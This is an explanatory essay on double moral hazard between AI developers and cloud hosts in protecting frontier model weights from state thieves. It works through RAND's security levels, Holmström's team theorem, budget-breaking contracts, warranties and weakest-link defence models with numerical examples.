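# Double moral hazard in the security of frontier AI models hosted by cloud providers

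## Who secures what when a frontier model runs in another company's data centre

In the economics of contracts, double moral hazard arises when a result depends on the work of two parties and neither can see well enough how hard the other is working. The security of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, often fits this description. The company that trains a model (the developer) commonly rents computers from another company that owns the data centre (the host), and both have to work to keep thieves out. If a thief gets in anyway, both suffer, and it may be hard to tell whose lapse was to blame. Economic theory suggests that each company may then do less than the two would have agreed on if they could watch each other. The question here is whether this arrangement leaves a model less well defended against a foreign intelligence service than it would be if one company owned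 both the model and the machines.

### What there is to steal, and where it sits

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the starting point for most later work on the subject, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Newer models have long since overtaken both of these, but stealing a model's weights still avoids the cost of training. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which RAND thought he might infer from the weights.

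A state has reasons to steal model weights beyond the saving. A rival that obtained the weights could erase years of technological advantage and remove the model's safeguards, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards caution. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a newer motive in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. As models begin to automate AI research, more of their value comes from use inside the developer's company, and a state has strong incentives to acquire that capability or stop a rival from having it.

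Copies of a model's weights can exist in many places. RAND considered five environments: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public service over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. The May 2025 talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, added researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected developers to pull weights back into data centres. A developer can keep the weights encrypted in storage. But when the model is trained or served, specialised chips called accelerators have to load the weights into memory and compute with them, and the weights are normally unencrypted during that process.

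### The layers and their keepers

Cloud companies sell three broad kinds of service. Under infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines, storage and networking and installs nearly everything else. Under platform as a service, the host also manages the operating system and the environment in which the customer's programs run. Under software as a service, the customer uses a finished application, such as email. The table combines the divisions of labour in the US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Shared Responsibility Model*, and charts published by Microsoft and Google Cloud. In the table, the AI developer is the customer.

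| Layer | Infrastructure service | Platform service | Software service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Host | Host | Host |
| Hardware | Host | Host | Host |
| Firmware (code built into the machines) | Host, relying on chip makers | Host, relying on chip makers | Host, relying on chip makers |
| Hypervisor (divides one machine among tenants) | Host | Host | Host |
| Operating system on the rented machine | Developer | Host | Host |
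| Identity system | Host runs it, developer configures it | Host runs it, developer configures it | Host runs it, developer configures it |
| Storage | Host supplies it, developer controls data and access | Host runs more of it, developer controls data and access | Host runs it, developer controls data and access |
| Application code | Developer | Developer, with some shared controls | Mostly host |
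| Staff accounts | Each company its own | Each company its own | Each company its own |

These are general schemes for ordinary customers, and a large developer may negotiate something different. A developer that trains on rented accelerators falls mainly in the first column. Its staff will probably also use software services, and a password or key leaked through one of them can matter as much as a flaw in the training cluster.

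The customer and the host share responsibility for the identity system, which controls who can log in and what they can access. In the example of multi-factor authentication from Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017), the customer has to turn it on and set it up, and the host has to make sure it works.

The hypervisor runs beneath everything the developer installs, which gives whoever controls it power over that software. Engineers have tried to reduce that power with confidential computing, in which the chip keeps a program's memory unreadable to the hypervisor. The company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the building too. *C8s* (2026), a confidential computing design, assumes that this company may be hostile when it operates the hypervisor, but relies on it not to attack the chips physically. The developer therefore still depends on the host's guards and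 technicians. Thiergart and colleagues also found gaps in commercial accelerators. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of a separate processor, and the commercial threat models leave out physical attack.

Under single-owner hosting, one company is responsible for everything in the table. Microsoft describes a company that runs its own data centre with the phrase "You own the whole stack".

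### Shared responsibility

The cloud industry calls this division the shared responsibility model. In AWS's version, the host is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" it. Some duties, such as patching, fall to both. AWS patches the machines it owns, and the customer patches the operating system it has installed on them.

The Australian government notice *Is a misunderstanding of shared responsibility leaving gaps in your cloud security?* (October 2025) explains that duties often overlap, and warns that a gap can open when the customer and the host each assume that the other is covering a task. The NSA describes a one-sided version of this mistake, in which customers assume that the host protects more than it does.

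A clear chart of responsibilities can resolve a misunderstanding, but it does much less about moral hazard, where both companies know whose job a task is and one does it less thoroughly than the other would like. Moral hazard arises when the work is hard for the other company to observe, and here that is true of both companies' work. The NSA notes that customers usually cannot run security tests on the host's underlying infrastructure and must rely on third-party assessments. According to the Atlantic Council policy brief *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, cloud providers also do not comprehensively disclose flaws that they can fix without any action from the customer.

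The host also has an incomplete view of the customer. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's security chief, told members of Congress that AWS could not be certain whether a customer's firewall was misconfigured, because only the customer knows what it intended the firewall to do. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported the exchange. Schmidt had an obvious interest in blaming the customer, but his point about intention seems right, because a scan can detect an opening in a firewall without showing whether the customer intended it.

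In the same article, however, security consultant Barak Engel argued that the big cloud companies protect their infrastructure better than most customers' own security teams could, because they have enough money to attract major lawsuits after a serious failure. If he is right, the host has plenty of reason to work hard on security even when nobody is monitoring its effort. The strength of that incentive depends on the liability caps in the contracts.

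### Two ways to lose the weights

Suppose a developer keeps an encrypted copy of its model weights in the host's storage and holds the key itself. An intruder who gets past the barriers between the host's customers can copy the file but cannot use it without the key, so the theft succeeds only if the developer has also been careless with the key. If it does succeed, each company can truthfully say that the theft would have failed had the other done its job.

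Suppose a research team at the developer has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine outside the data centre. An intruder can steal that copy without getting past the host's guards, hypervisor or storage protections. Equally, a corrupt technician at the host can read the weights from the memory of a running machine that lacks confidential computing, however well the developer protects its keys.

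RAND's analysis gives reason to worry about thefts that need only one failure. RAND listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories and warned that different kinds can offer independent routes to the weights, so extra spending against one does not make up for neglect of another. A well-funded intelligence service can try several routes, and each additional operation is often cheap because the service has already paid for its tools. Defenders use layers of security so that a theft requires several failures instead of one. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers against criminal syndicates, four against ordinary state operations and eight against the most determined state operations.

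### RAND's five security levels

Those benchmarks come from a scale that much of the field now uses. RAND defined its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and the top states can run more than a hundred of these a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

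RAND addressed its measures to AI organisations, but many of the demanding measures concern things that a developer under split hosting does not own. SL4 includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are held, and RAND noted that this level may change how data centres are set up. SL5 includes storage on a completely isolated network and much heavier guarding. A developer that rents its machines has to persuade or pay the host to do these things, and then check whether it has.

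Later work has built on the scale without changing its definitions. RAND revised the study in June 2024, but only to correct formatting and to add acknowledgments and some appendix material. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme by the study's first-named author, Sella Nevo, keeps the same levels. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a preliminary draft of March 2026, adds detail to the top level, SL5. It describes the opponent as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with up to $1 billion, and it puts the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building. The drafters want developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they started with facilities and hardware because nobody can add those at short notice. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, applies a parallel set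 of five levels to research know-how, which a person can give away in a short conversation.

### The economics in a bicycle shed

A simple example introduces the economic terms. Two households share a shed, and each keeps £500 worth of bicycles in it. If neither household checks the shed, there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a thief empties it. Checking it every night costs a household £60 a year in time and effort, and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points whether or not the other household also checks.

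If one household does the checking, the two households together save an average of £100 a year, well above the cost of checking. But the household that checks gets only £50 of that saving, which is less than the checking costs it. Both households face the same choice, so neither checks.

The checking is **hidden effort**. Neither household watches the other, so nobody could enforce a promise to check. **Moral hazard** is the tendency to take too little care when somebody else bears part of the resulting loss and cannot see how much care you take. Here it is double because it affects both households. A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of choices from which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. The households are in a Nash equilibrium when neither checks. Each then expects to lose £150 a year, but a household that began checking alone would bear £160, made up of £100 in expected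 losses and £60 in effort. **First-best effort** is what the two would choose if each could see and enforce the other's checking. Both would check, and each would bear £110 instead of £150. Without enforcement, the agreement would fail because either household could secretly stop checking and reduce its own total to £100.

The arithmetic assumes that each household's care helps by the same amount regardless of what the other does. If there were two doors and each household had to lock one, leaving either open would undo the other household's work, and the sums would change. The two thefts described earlier differ in much the same way.

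Someone who owned the shed and all the bicycles would count the full £100 each time and take both precautions, which is the case for expecting single-owner hosting to be safer. But suppose the shed also holds a ladder, which the thief would use to do £5,000 of damage along the rest of the street. A stronger door, at £300 a year, would remove the last ten per cent of risk, saving the owner £100 and the neighbours £500. The owner will not buy it, although the total saving is twice the price.

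The bicycles stand for **private loss**, the damage to the developer and the host, such as a lost lead over competitors, lost customers and a damaged reputation. The neighbours' £5,000 stands for **external harm**, the damage to everyone else. *AI Security Priorities* mentions both when it warns that theft can endanger a developer's business and a country's competitiveness. In economists' models of a contract between two parties, first-best effort accounts for only the private loss. So a developer and a host could cooperate perfectly and still protect the weights less well than their country would want.

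A comparison of split hosting with single-owner hosting against a state attacker should therefore distinguish two shortfalls in security. The first comes from dividing the work between two companies, and common ownership might remove it. The second comes from harm that neither company pays for, and it remains under a single owner. No economist seems to have modelled either shortfall for frontier weights, so any estimate of their size must rely on general theory and evidence from neighbouring fields.

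## Theory of teams: why two parties with hidden effort both do too little

The study of hidden effort in teams began with a question about why firms exist. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks, an example of what they called team production. Someone who sees only the total weight loaded in a day cannot tell how much each man contributed. Each man has the same reason to slack off as the households that shared a bicycle shed, because he bears only part of the resulting loss.

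Alchian and Demsetz's solution was a boss who specialises in watching the others, decides what each is worth and can replace anyone who shirks. The boss might shirk too, so he keeps whatever remains after he has paid the team, which means he loses money when he overlooks a lapse. They offered this as an account of the ordinary capitalist firm.

A developer and a host that protect the same weights have no such boss. The developer cannot dismiss the host's guards, and the host has no say in how the developer's researchers handle their keys. But the two companies do have a contract, and a court can enforce payments that depend on something everyone can see, such as whether a theft took place. Much of the later theory is about how far such payments can replace supervision.

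### A worked example

Suppose that a theft of the weights would cost the developer and the host $100 million between them. If neither makes any special effort, the chance of a theft is 50 per cent. Each unit of effort by either company lowers that chance by one percentage point. Each unit costs a company more than the one before, with e units costing 0.1e² million dollars in total, so the first unit costs $100,000 and the fifth costs $900,000. The figures are illustrative and leave out harm to anyone other than the two companies.

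Each unit of effort lowers the chance of a $100 million loss by one percentage point, which saves $1 million on average. Effort of e units on a job costs 0.1e² million dollars, so the marginal cost is 0.2e million dollars per unit. A single owner who does both jobs adds effort until this marginal cost reaches $1 million, at 5 units on each job. The chance of a theft then falls to 40 per cent.

When two companies share the loss, the developer bears a fraction s and the host bears the rest. Each company's share is the damage it suffers directly, adjusted for any payment the contract requires between them. A unit of the developer's effort still saves $1 million, but the developer receives only s million of that, so it stops at 5s units. The host stops at 5(1 − s) units. If they split the loss evenly, each chooses 2.5 units and the chance of a theft is 45 per cent.

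| Who bears the loss | Developer's effort | Host's effort | Chance of theft | Expected loss ($m) | Cost of effort ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single owner | 5 | 5 | 40% | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Each company half | 2.5 | 2.5 | 45% | 45 | 1.25 | 46.25 |
| Developer 80%, host 20% | 4 | 1 | 45% | 45 | 1.7 | 46.7 |
| Developer all, host nothing | 5 | 0 | 45% | 45 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

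A promise by each company to supply 5 units would fail for the same reason as the households' agreement to check the shed. Under an even split of the loss, a company that secretly cut its effort from 5 units to 2.5 would save $1.875 million and add only $1.25 million to its own expected loss.

The chance of a theft is the same in all three shared cases because the efforts, 5s and 5(1 − s), always add up to 5. Moving the loss from one company to the other lowers one company's effort by as much as it raises the other's. The total cost does change, because 2.5 units from each company cost less than 5 units from one. In this symmetric case, then, negotiating over the liability clause changes how much each company spends but not the chance of a theft.

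That result does not hold if the host's effort costs half as much as the developer's, 0.05e² instead of 0.1e². The host then chooses 10(1 − s) units, and the chance of a theft is 45 per cent if the developer bears the whole loss, 42.5 per cent under an even split and 40 per cent if the host bears it all. A single owner would reduce it to 35 per cent. The two companies would choose the contract that minimises their joint cost, in which the host bears two thirds of the loss and the chance of a theft is about 41.7 per cent. Putting the whole loss on the host would make the weights safer but would cost the companies about $0.8 million more.

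The result also depends on the shape of the cost curve. If the cost of effort rose with the cube of effort, scaled so that a single owner still chose 5 and 5, splitting the loss evenly would leave the chance of a theft at about 43 per cent, against 45 per cent if one company bore the whole loss.

Dividing responsibility between two companies reduces security more when effort is more effective. In the basic example, a single owner's effort lowers the chance of a theft by ten points, and the two companies' effort lowers it by five. If each unit of effort removed two points instead of one, a single owner would bring the chance down to 10 per cent and two companies only to 30 per cent. If each unit removed a fifth of a point, the figures would be 49.6 and 49.8 per cent. In this model, two companies always achieve half the reduction that a single owner would, so the division does most damage against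 attackers whom effort can stop. RAND's judgement in 2024 that nobody could yet withstand the most determined state operations would suggest that the division makes little difference against those attackers, at least until better defences exist.

Adding more companies makes the problem worse. Suppose a chip supplier and a software contractor join the basic example, each with the same costs and the same effect on security. A single owner of all four businesses would put in 20 units and bring the chance of a theft down to 30 per cent. Four separate companies sharing the same $100 million would still put in only 5 units in total, and the chance would stay at 45 per cent. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, reached the related conclusion that small teams of employees can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees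 only their joint output.

### Holmström's theorem

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that in a broad class of cases no contract can bring both companies up to 5 units, even one more sophisticated than a fixed percentage split.

Holmström's model has two or more members. Member i chooses an effort aᵢ that nobody else can see and that costs him vᵢ(aᵢ). Together the efforts produce an output worth x, which rises smoothly with each effort, without increasing returns. A sharing rule pays member i an amount sᵢ(x), which can depend on the output but not on the efforts. The payments always add up to exactly x, a condition called budget balance. The rule can fine a member by making his payment negative, but the fine must go to other members. Every member is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average amount of money he gets. Holmström's theorem is that if the first-best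 requires effort from every member, no sharing rule that balances the budget makes it a Nash equilibrium.

There is a short argument from calculus. At first best, a little more effort by member i adds as much to output as it costs him:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Left to himself, member i counts only the part of the extra output that the rule pays to him. He therefore stops where

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

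Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, which means each member receives a full dollar for every extra dollar of output. With two members, that would require paying out two dollars for each extra dollar of output, but their shares of that dollar add up to only one dollar.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in the published proof, labels this argument a "Fake Proof". The argument assumes that the payment has a slope at the first-best output, but a contract need not be smooth. A contract might pay a bonus if output reaches the first-best level and nothing if output falls a dollar short. The payment then jumps at the first-best level, so sᵢ′(x) does not exist at the output the contract is meant to bring about.

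The general argument does not rely on the slope of the contract. Suppose a budget-balanced contract did support first-best effort, and one member cut back just enough to lower output by a small amount ε. Near first best, a small cut in effort saves the member about as much as the output it loses, so he saves about ε. To deter him, the contract has to lower his pay by at least that much. But the contract depends only on output, and any other member could have caused the same shortfall, so it has to lower everyone's pay by about ε. With n members, total pay must then fall by about nε, which is impossible because under budget balance it cannot fall by more than the lost output, ε. Border makes this approximate argument exact by letting ε shrink towards zero.

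In the example, suppose the expected saving from security work were a certain output and one company cut its effort from 5 units to 4.9. Output would fall by $100,000, and the company would save $99,000 on effort. Deterring both companies would require pay cuts totaling at least $198,000, but only $100,000 would be available to cut.

### From output to theft

In Holmström's model, output depends only on effort, so a shortfall proves that somebody shirked. Theft also depends on chance, so neither a theft nor years without one proves how careful the two companies were.

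The impossibility is easier to prove for a contract that depends only on whether a theft occurs. Such a contract can be summarized by one number for each company, which is how much worse off a theft leaves it. If money passes only between the two companies, their numbers add up to the private loss, $100 million in the example. First-best effort requires each number to be $100 million, so they would have to add up to $200 million. Because the outcome takes only two values, there is also no threshold at which a jump in payments could help.

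Contracts can do better when random outcomes carry more information. *Efficiency in partnerships* (Legros and Matsushima, 1991) derives the necessary and sufficient condition for a partnership with random output to sustain full efficiency. When the partners' liability is limited, only the average limit affects whether this condition can be met, so a partner who can bear large losses can make up for one who can bear only small losses.

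The theorem also has exceptions where output is certain. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, argued that economists had overstated the damage from free riding. Many partnerships can sustain first-best effort if their members choose from a short list of actions rather than a continuous range, or if output depends on the scarcer of the inputs, as it does in a weakest-link defence. Some security work is closer to a yes-or-no choice than to a continuous range. In the bicycle shed example, each household would have done its nightly check under an even split if checking had cost £40 a year instead of £60, because its share of the saving was £50.

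Legros and Matthews also showed that a partnership can come close to first best when effort does vary smoothly, by having one partner deliberately take an inefficient action with a small probability. How close it can come depends on how much liability the partners can bear, so a host whose contract caps its liability at a low figure could make little use of this method.

Another exception arises when the slightest lapse makes disaster certain, because each member then knows that falling short would cause it. The teaching slides *Joint Production by Many Agents* explain why this fails in practice. When outcomes are partly random, a small lapse only slightly raises the odds of failure, so members free ride again. They also free ride when they don't know how much effort is needed to prevent failure. Both conditions hold for the security of model weights. A company that trims its security budget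 slightly makes a theft slightly more likely, and nobody outside an intelligence service knows exactly how much effort would prevent one.

### Sending the penalty outside the team

The theorem holds because every dollar stays within the team, and Holmström saw that dropping this condition would solve the problem. In a simple scheme given by Border, each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the first-best level and nothing otherwise. Each bonus exceeds the member's cost of effort, and the bonuses add up to less than the output. Anyone who shirks loses his whole bonus, so each member is willing to work if he expects the others to.

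The difficulty comes after a shortfall, when the contract gives the members none of the output they did produce. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that they would all rather cancel the contract and share that output. To bind themselves, they need an outsider, whom economists call a budget breaker, to collect the forfeited money and refuse to release them from the contract. A UNSW explainer, *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016), gives a venture capitalist as an example.

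Unlike the boss in Alchian and Demsetz, a budget breaker does not need to watch anyone. Holmström concluded from this that a business whose owners and workers are partly separate people should have an advantage over a partnership that divides everything among those who do the work, because the owners can hold money back.

The penalty doesn't have to be all or nothing either. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) describes a gentler version, in which a firm pays each worker in proportion to the team's output, plus a fixed amount that can be negative. If the workers are indifferent to risk, the firm can pay each of them the full value of any extra output and recover the money through fixed charges.

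In the worked example, the developer and the host would split the $100 million loss evenly, and after a theft each would also pay $50 million to an outsider. Each would then have $100 million at stake, so each would choose 5 units of effort, and the chance of a theft would fall to 40 per cent. The outsider would collect $40 million on average, so it could afford to pay the companies $20 million each in advance. The companies' total expected cost would fall from $46.25 million to $45 million, the same as a single owner's.

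But the outsider also gains $100 million from a theft. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this third party brings a moral hazard of its own, so the promised equilibrium may not be credible. They used this argument to explain why supervision is far more common than budget breaking, even though budget breaking would save firms the expense of supervision.

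The outsider could undermine the scheme by bribing the host. Suppose it secretly offers to pay the host to cut its effort from 5 units to zero. The chance of a theft rises by five percentage points, which is worth $5 million to the outsider. The host expects to lose another $5 million but saves $2.5 million in effort, so any bribe between $2.5 million and $5 million leaves both better off. The developer bears an extra $5 million in expected loss. A developer that foresaw this would not sign, and it would have another reason to refuse because the contract would let the outsider profit when a foreign intelligence service steals the model.

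A government fine would also take money out of the pair after a theft, and officials have no obvious motive to bribe a host into carelessness. A fine of $50 million on each company would produce the same effort as the private scheme. But the companies would no longer receive the $20 million each that the outsider paid in advance, unless the government returned the money in a form that did not depend on thefts.

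Rasmusen looked for a contract that keeps all the money inside the team. He assumes that members are risk-averse, meaning that they dislike a gamble even when it costs them nothing on average. In his "scapegoat" contract, low output triggers a lottery in which one member pays a heavy penalty and the others divide it. In the "massacre" contract, everyone pays except one randomly chosen member, who collects all the penalties. With two members, both contracts amount to a coin toss in which the loser pays the winner. The payments cancel out, so the budget balances, but both members work to avoid the gamble. This works if they are risk-averse enough or can lose enough. If the members are identical, the massacre contract achieves first best whenever any balanced contract can.

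Rasmusen acknowledged his model's main weakness, which is that it leaves out bad luck. In equilibrium everyone works, output never falls short, and the lottery is never held. In the worked example, however, a theft occurs 40 per cent of the time even at first-best effort, so a developer and a host that had both kept their promises would regularly face a lottery over a ruinous sum. Large companies whose shareholders invest in many firms may also be less averse to risk than the team members in Rasmusen's model, in which case the stakes would have to be even larger.

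### What better evidence can do

After a theft, investigators usually find evidence of how it happened, such as a stolen password, an unpatched server or a missing log. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains when a contract should use such evidence. An extra signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what someone did, given the outcome that the contract already depends on. He and Steven Shavell had both reached this result, the informativeness principle, in 1979.

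His example is burglary insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes. The insurer should then charge the householder a fixed deductible for any burglary and cover the rest, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the precautions. Similarly, the commercial damage from stolen weights depends largely on who the thief is and what he does with the model, so it is probably a poor guide to how hard the host worked to prevent the theft. Whether the host had installed last month's patches is a better guide. The experience of other hosts can also help. If intruders used one newly discovered flaw to get into several clouds in the same month, a theft from any one of them is weaker evidence of neglect.

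The lecture also shows why hidden effort is much harder to handle on two sides than on one. If only the host's effort were hidden and the host were risk-neutral, a contract that made the host bear the whole loss would lead it to choose first-best effort. With two hidden efforts, each company would have to bear the whole loss.

The discussion paper *Joint Production in Teams* shows when a team whose output has several measurable dimensions can escape the theorem. Each of the team's n members chooses one or more kinds of effort, and the total number of efforts is the sum of these across members. A contract that balances the budget and limits everyone's liability can generally achieve first best if and only if the total number of efforts, divided by n − 1, is smaller than the number of output dimensions. For two companies with one effort each, the result of the division is 2, so they need at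 least three output dimensions, but a contract that depends only on whether the weights were stolen has one.

The number of dimensions required grows quickly with the number of tasks. If the developer and the host each made separate decisions about five kinds of security work, they would need at least eleven dimensions. RAND counted 38 kinds of attack, and the defences against them can hardly be treated as one effort per company. Adding a third member helps because it increases the divisor, so three companies with one effort each need only two dimensions. The extra dimensions must also be results that both sides can verify and write into the contract, which rules out entries in the host's private incident log.

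In the smooth cases that Holmström considered, two partners cannot reach first-best effort even if one can inspect the other. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, studied partnerships in which one member sees exactly what some of the others do and then files a report that affects everyone's pay. Suppose the developer can observe the host, and the contract makes the host pay the developer whenever the developer reports that the host shirked. The developer can then shirk, blame the host and collect the payment. A payment small enough to remove that temptation is too small to deter the host from shirking.

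With three or more partners, Miller found that a single observer who can see just one other member is enough. The contract can fine the accused partner and give the money to a third partner instead of the accuser. It also reduces the observer's own share after any shortfall, whoever caused it, so that he cannot avoid the loss by making a false accusation. The result does not apply directly to theft, which is a matter of chance, because output in Miller's model is certain. But it suggests that a developer's right to audit its host would be worth more if a third company with its own money at stake stood to receive the penalty.

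### Warranties as partial cover

Product warranties address a milder version of the same problem. How long a washing machine lasts depends on how well the manufacturer builds it and how carefully the buyer uses it, and neither can observe the other's effort. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) models warranties as a response to this problem. In the model, the best warranty covers only part of the loss, because full coverage would give the buyer little reason to take care and no coverage would give the manufacturer little reason to build well.

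The worked example has the same structure when the theft harms the developer first and the host refunds part of the loss. If the host refunds the full loss, it exerts 5 units of effort and the developer exerts none, for a total cost of $47.5 million. If the host refunds nothing, the developer exerts 5 units and the host none, and the total cost is the same. Refunding half the loss lowers the total cost to $46.25 million, the lowest possible under any such contract but still above the $45 million under a single owner.

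Cooper and Ross also asked how warranty cover and product quality should vary together. In the example, the best refund is larger when the host's effort costs less. When the host's effort costs half as much as the developer's, the best refund is two thirds, and the host also works harder. When the costs are reversed, the best refund falls to one third. A host may therefore offer a small refund because its customers are better able to prevent the loss, rather than because it is careless.

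Manufacturers' warranties usually cover less as time passes and expire long before the product wears out. Ross and Cooper (1986), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, explained this pattern with a two-period model and found that, under certain conditions, a warranty whose terms differ between the periods can achieve first best. Timing can plausibly help because a manufacturer does its work before the sale and an owner takes care afterwards, so early and late failures carry different information. A host is only partly like a manufacturer, because it chooses the building and the hardware at the start, but its guards and engineers have to keep working for as long as the weights are there.

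## Theory of attack and defence: how the result depends on the way defences combine

In the worked example of a $100 million theft, each unit of the host's effort removes one percentage point of risk, however careful the developer is. With real defences, the reduction usually depends on the developer's care, because some thefts need a lapse by both companies and others need only one.

Economists often introduce this problem with an imaginary island whose residents each build a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than the least careful neighbour. This is the weakest-link case. In the opposite case, best shot, only the largest contribution counts. Both terms come from a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied these two cases, and the more familiar one in which efforts add up, to computer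 security.

### Three ways to combine two efforts

In Varian's model, two parties choose efforts x₁ and x₂. A system survives with probability P(F), where F is their combined effort:

- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂)
- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂)

Party i gains vᵢ if the system survives and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so it chooses its effort xᵢ to maximise vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ, where P(F) is the probability that the system survives given combined effort F. More combined effort always raises this probability, but each extra unit raises it by less than the one before.

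Suppose again that a theft would cost the developer and the host $100 million between them. Each unit of effort now costs $1 million, and the chance of a theft is e^(−F). With no effort a theft is certain, and each unit of F cuts the remaining risk by about 63 per cent. A company's stake is the part of the $100 million that it would bear.

| Chance of theft | Single owner | Stakes of 50 and 50 | Stakes of 90 and 10 |
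|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Weakest link | 2% | 2% (best equilibrium) | 10% (best equilibrium) |
| Best shot | 1% | 2% | 1.1% |

Under total effort, a single owner keeps adding effort until another unit would save only what it costs, which happens when 100e^(−F) = 1, at about 4.6 units. A developer with $90 million at stake stops when 90e^(−F) = 1, at 4.5 units, which leaves a 1.1 per cent chance of theft. The host would pay for more security only if that chance were above 10 per cent, so it does nothing. With equal stakes, neither company wants the total to exceed 3.9 units, and the chance of theft is 2 per cent. Varian's general result is that the party with the most to gain per dollar of effort determines the system's reliability and everyone else free rides on it. Best shot gives the same figures because only one party works there too.

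Under weakest link, a single owner must add two units of effort, one on each side, to raise F by one. It stops when 100e^(−F) = 2, at 3.9 units on each side and a 2 per cent chance of theft. When the developer's stake is 90 and the host's is 10, the host stops at 2.3 units, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of theft. The developer would like 4.5 units on both sides, but any effort it makes beyond the host's 2.3 has no effect. The efficient level of 3.9 lies between the levels the two companies want, as in Hirshleifer's corrected diagram.

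The lopsided split does little harm when security depends on total effort, because a company that bears 90 per cent of the loss has almost as much reason to invest in security as a single owner would. It does serious damage when security depends on the weakest link, because the company that bears less of the loss has less reason to invest, and its effort sets the level of security.

Equal stakes work well under weakest link because each company's share of the benefit then matches its share of the cost. Raising the minimum by one unit costs each company $1 million and brings it half the saving. A single owner would pay $2 million for the whole saving, so the ratio of cost to benefit is the same. If the host's effort cost $2 million a unit, the host would have to bear two thirds of the loss to keep the shares matched. Under total effort, by contrast, the loss should fall on whichever company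 can do the work more cheaply.

Most security work lies between these extremes. Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007), in *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, described the range between them using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one party's effort can replace another's. It is zero for weakest link and infinite for total effort. With constant unit costs and members who differ only in their shares, equal shares give the highest joint payoff whenever the elasticity is two or less. Above two, some groups do better with unequal shares. If each extra unit of a company's effort costs more than the last, equal shares are best over a wider range of elasticities. That is why an even split was cheapest in the earlier example, where efforts added up but unit costs rose.

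The number of companies also affects the comparison. If four companies shared the $100 million equally, the chance of a theft under total effort would be 4 per cent, against 1 per cent for a single owner. Under weakest link both figures would be 4 per cent, because the single owner would have four defences to strengthen. Varian also considered groups in which each member adds a stake of its own and members' costs differ. As such a group grows, its security becomes more reliable under total effort, because the group is more likely to include a member with low costs, and less reliable under weakest link, because it is also more likely to include one with high costs.

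### Why perfect complements escape the theorem

The equal-stakes result falls under an exception to Holmström's theorem that Legros and Matthews found for output that depends on the scarcer input. Economists call such inputs perfect complements, because extra effort by one member is useless without matching effort by the others.

The results differ because a small lapse does more damage under weakest link than in Holmström's smooth case. In the smooth case, a lapse that saves one member a dollar costs the team only about a dollar, which is too little to charge every member a dollar. Under weakest link, a company that saves a dollar also makes a dollar of its partner's effort useless. At first best, the lapse therefore costs the pair two dollars, which is enough to charge each company one.

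Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* reaches a similar conclusion about workers whose tasks must all succeed. If one worker shirks, the product fails for certain and the employer can punish the whole team, so colleagues' work cannot conceal the shirking. The result depends on that certainty, which is missing in security because a company can neglect its servers for years without losing anything.

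Weakest-link defence also has many equilibria. With equal stakes, any common level of effort from zero to 3.9 units is a Nash equilibrium, and the chance of a theft ranges from 100 per cent at zero effort to 2 per cent at 3.9 units. If the host supplies one unit, the developer has no reason to supply two. Both would be better off at 3.9 units, but neither can bring that about by raising only its own effort.

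Varian and Hirshleifer both expected the best equilibrium to prevail. Varian thought this natural because both parties prefer it. The expectation seems reasonable for two companies that talk regularly, but less so if each privately suspects the other of cutting corners. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient when each participant knows only its own costs.

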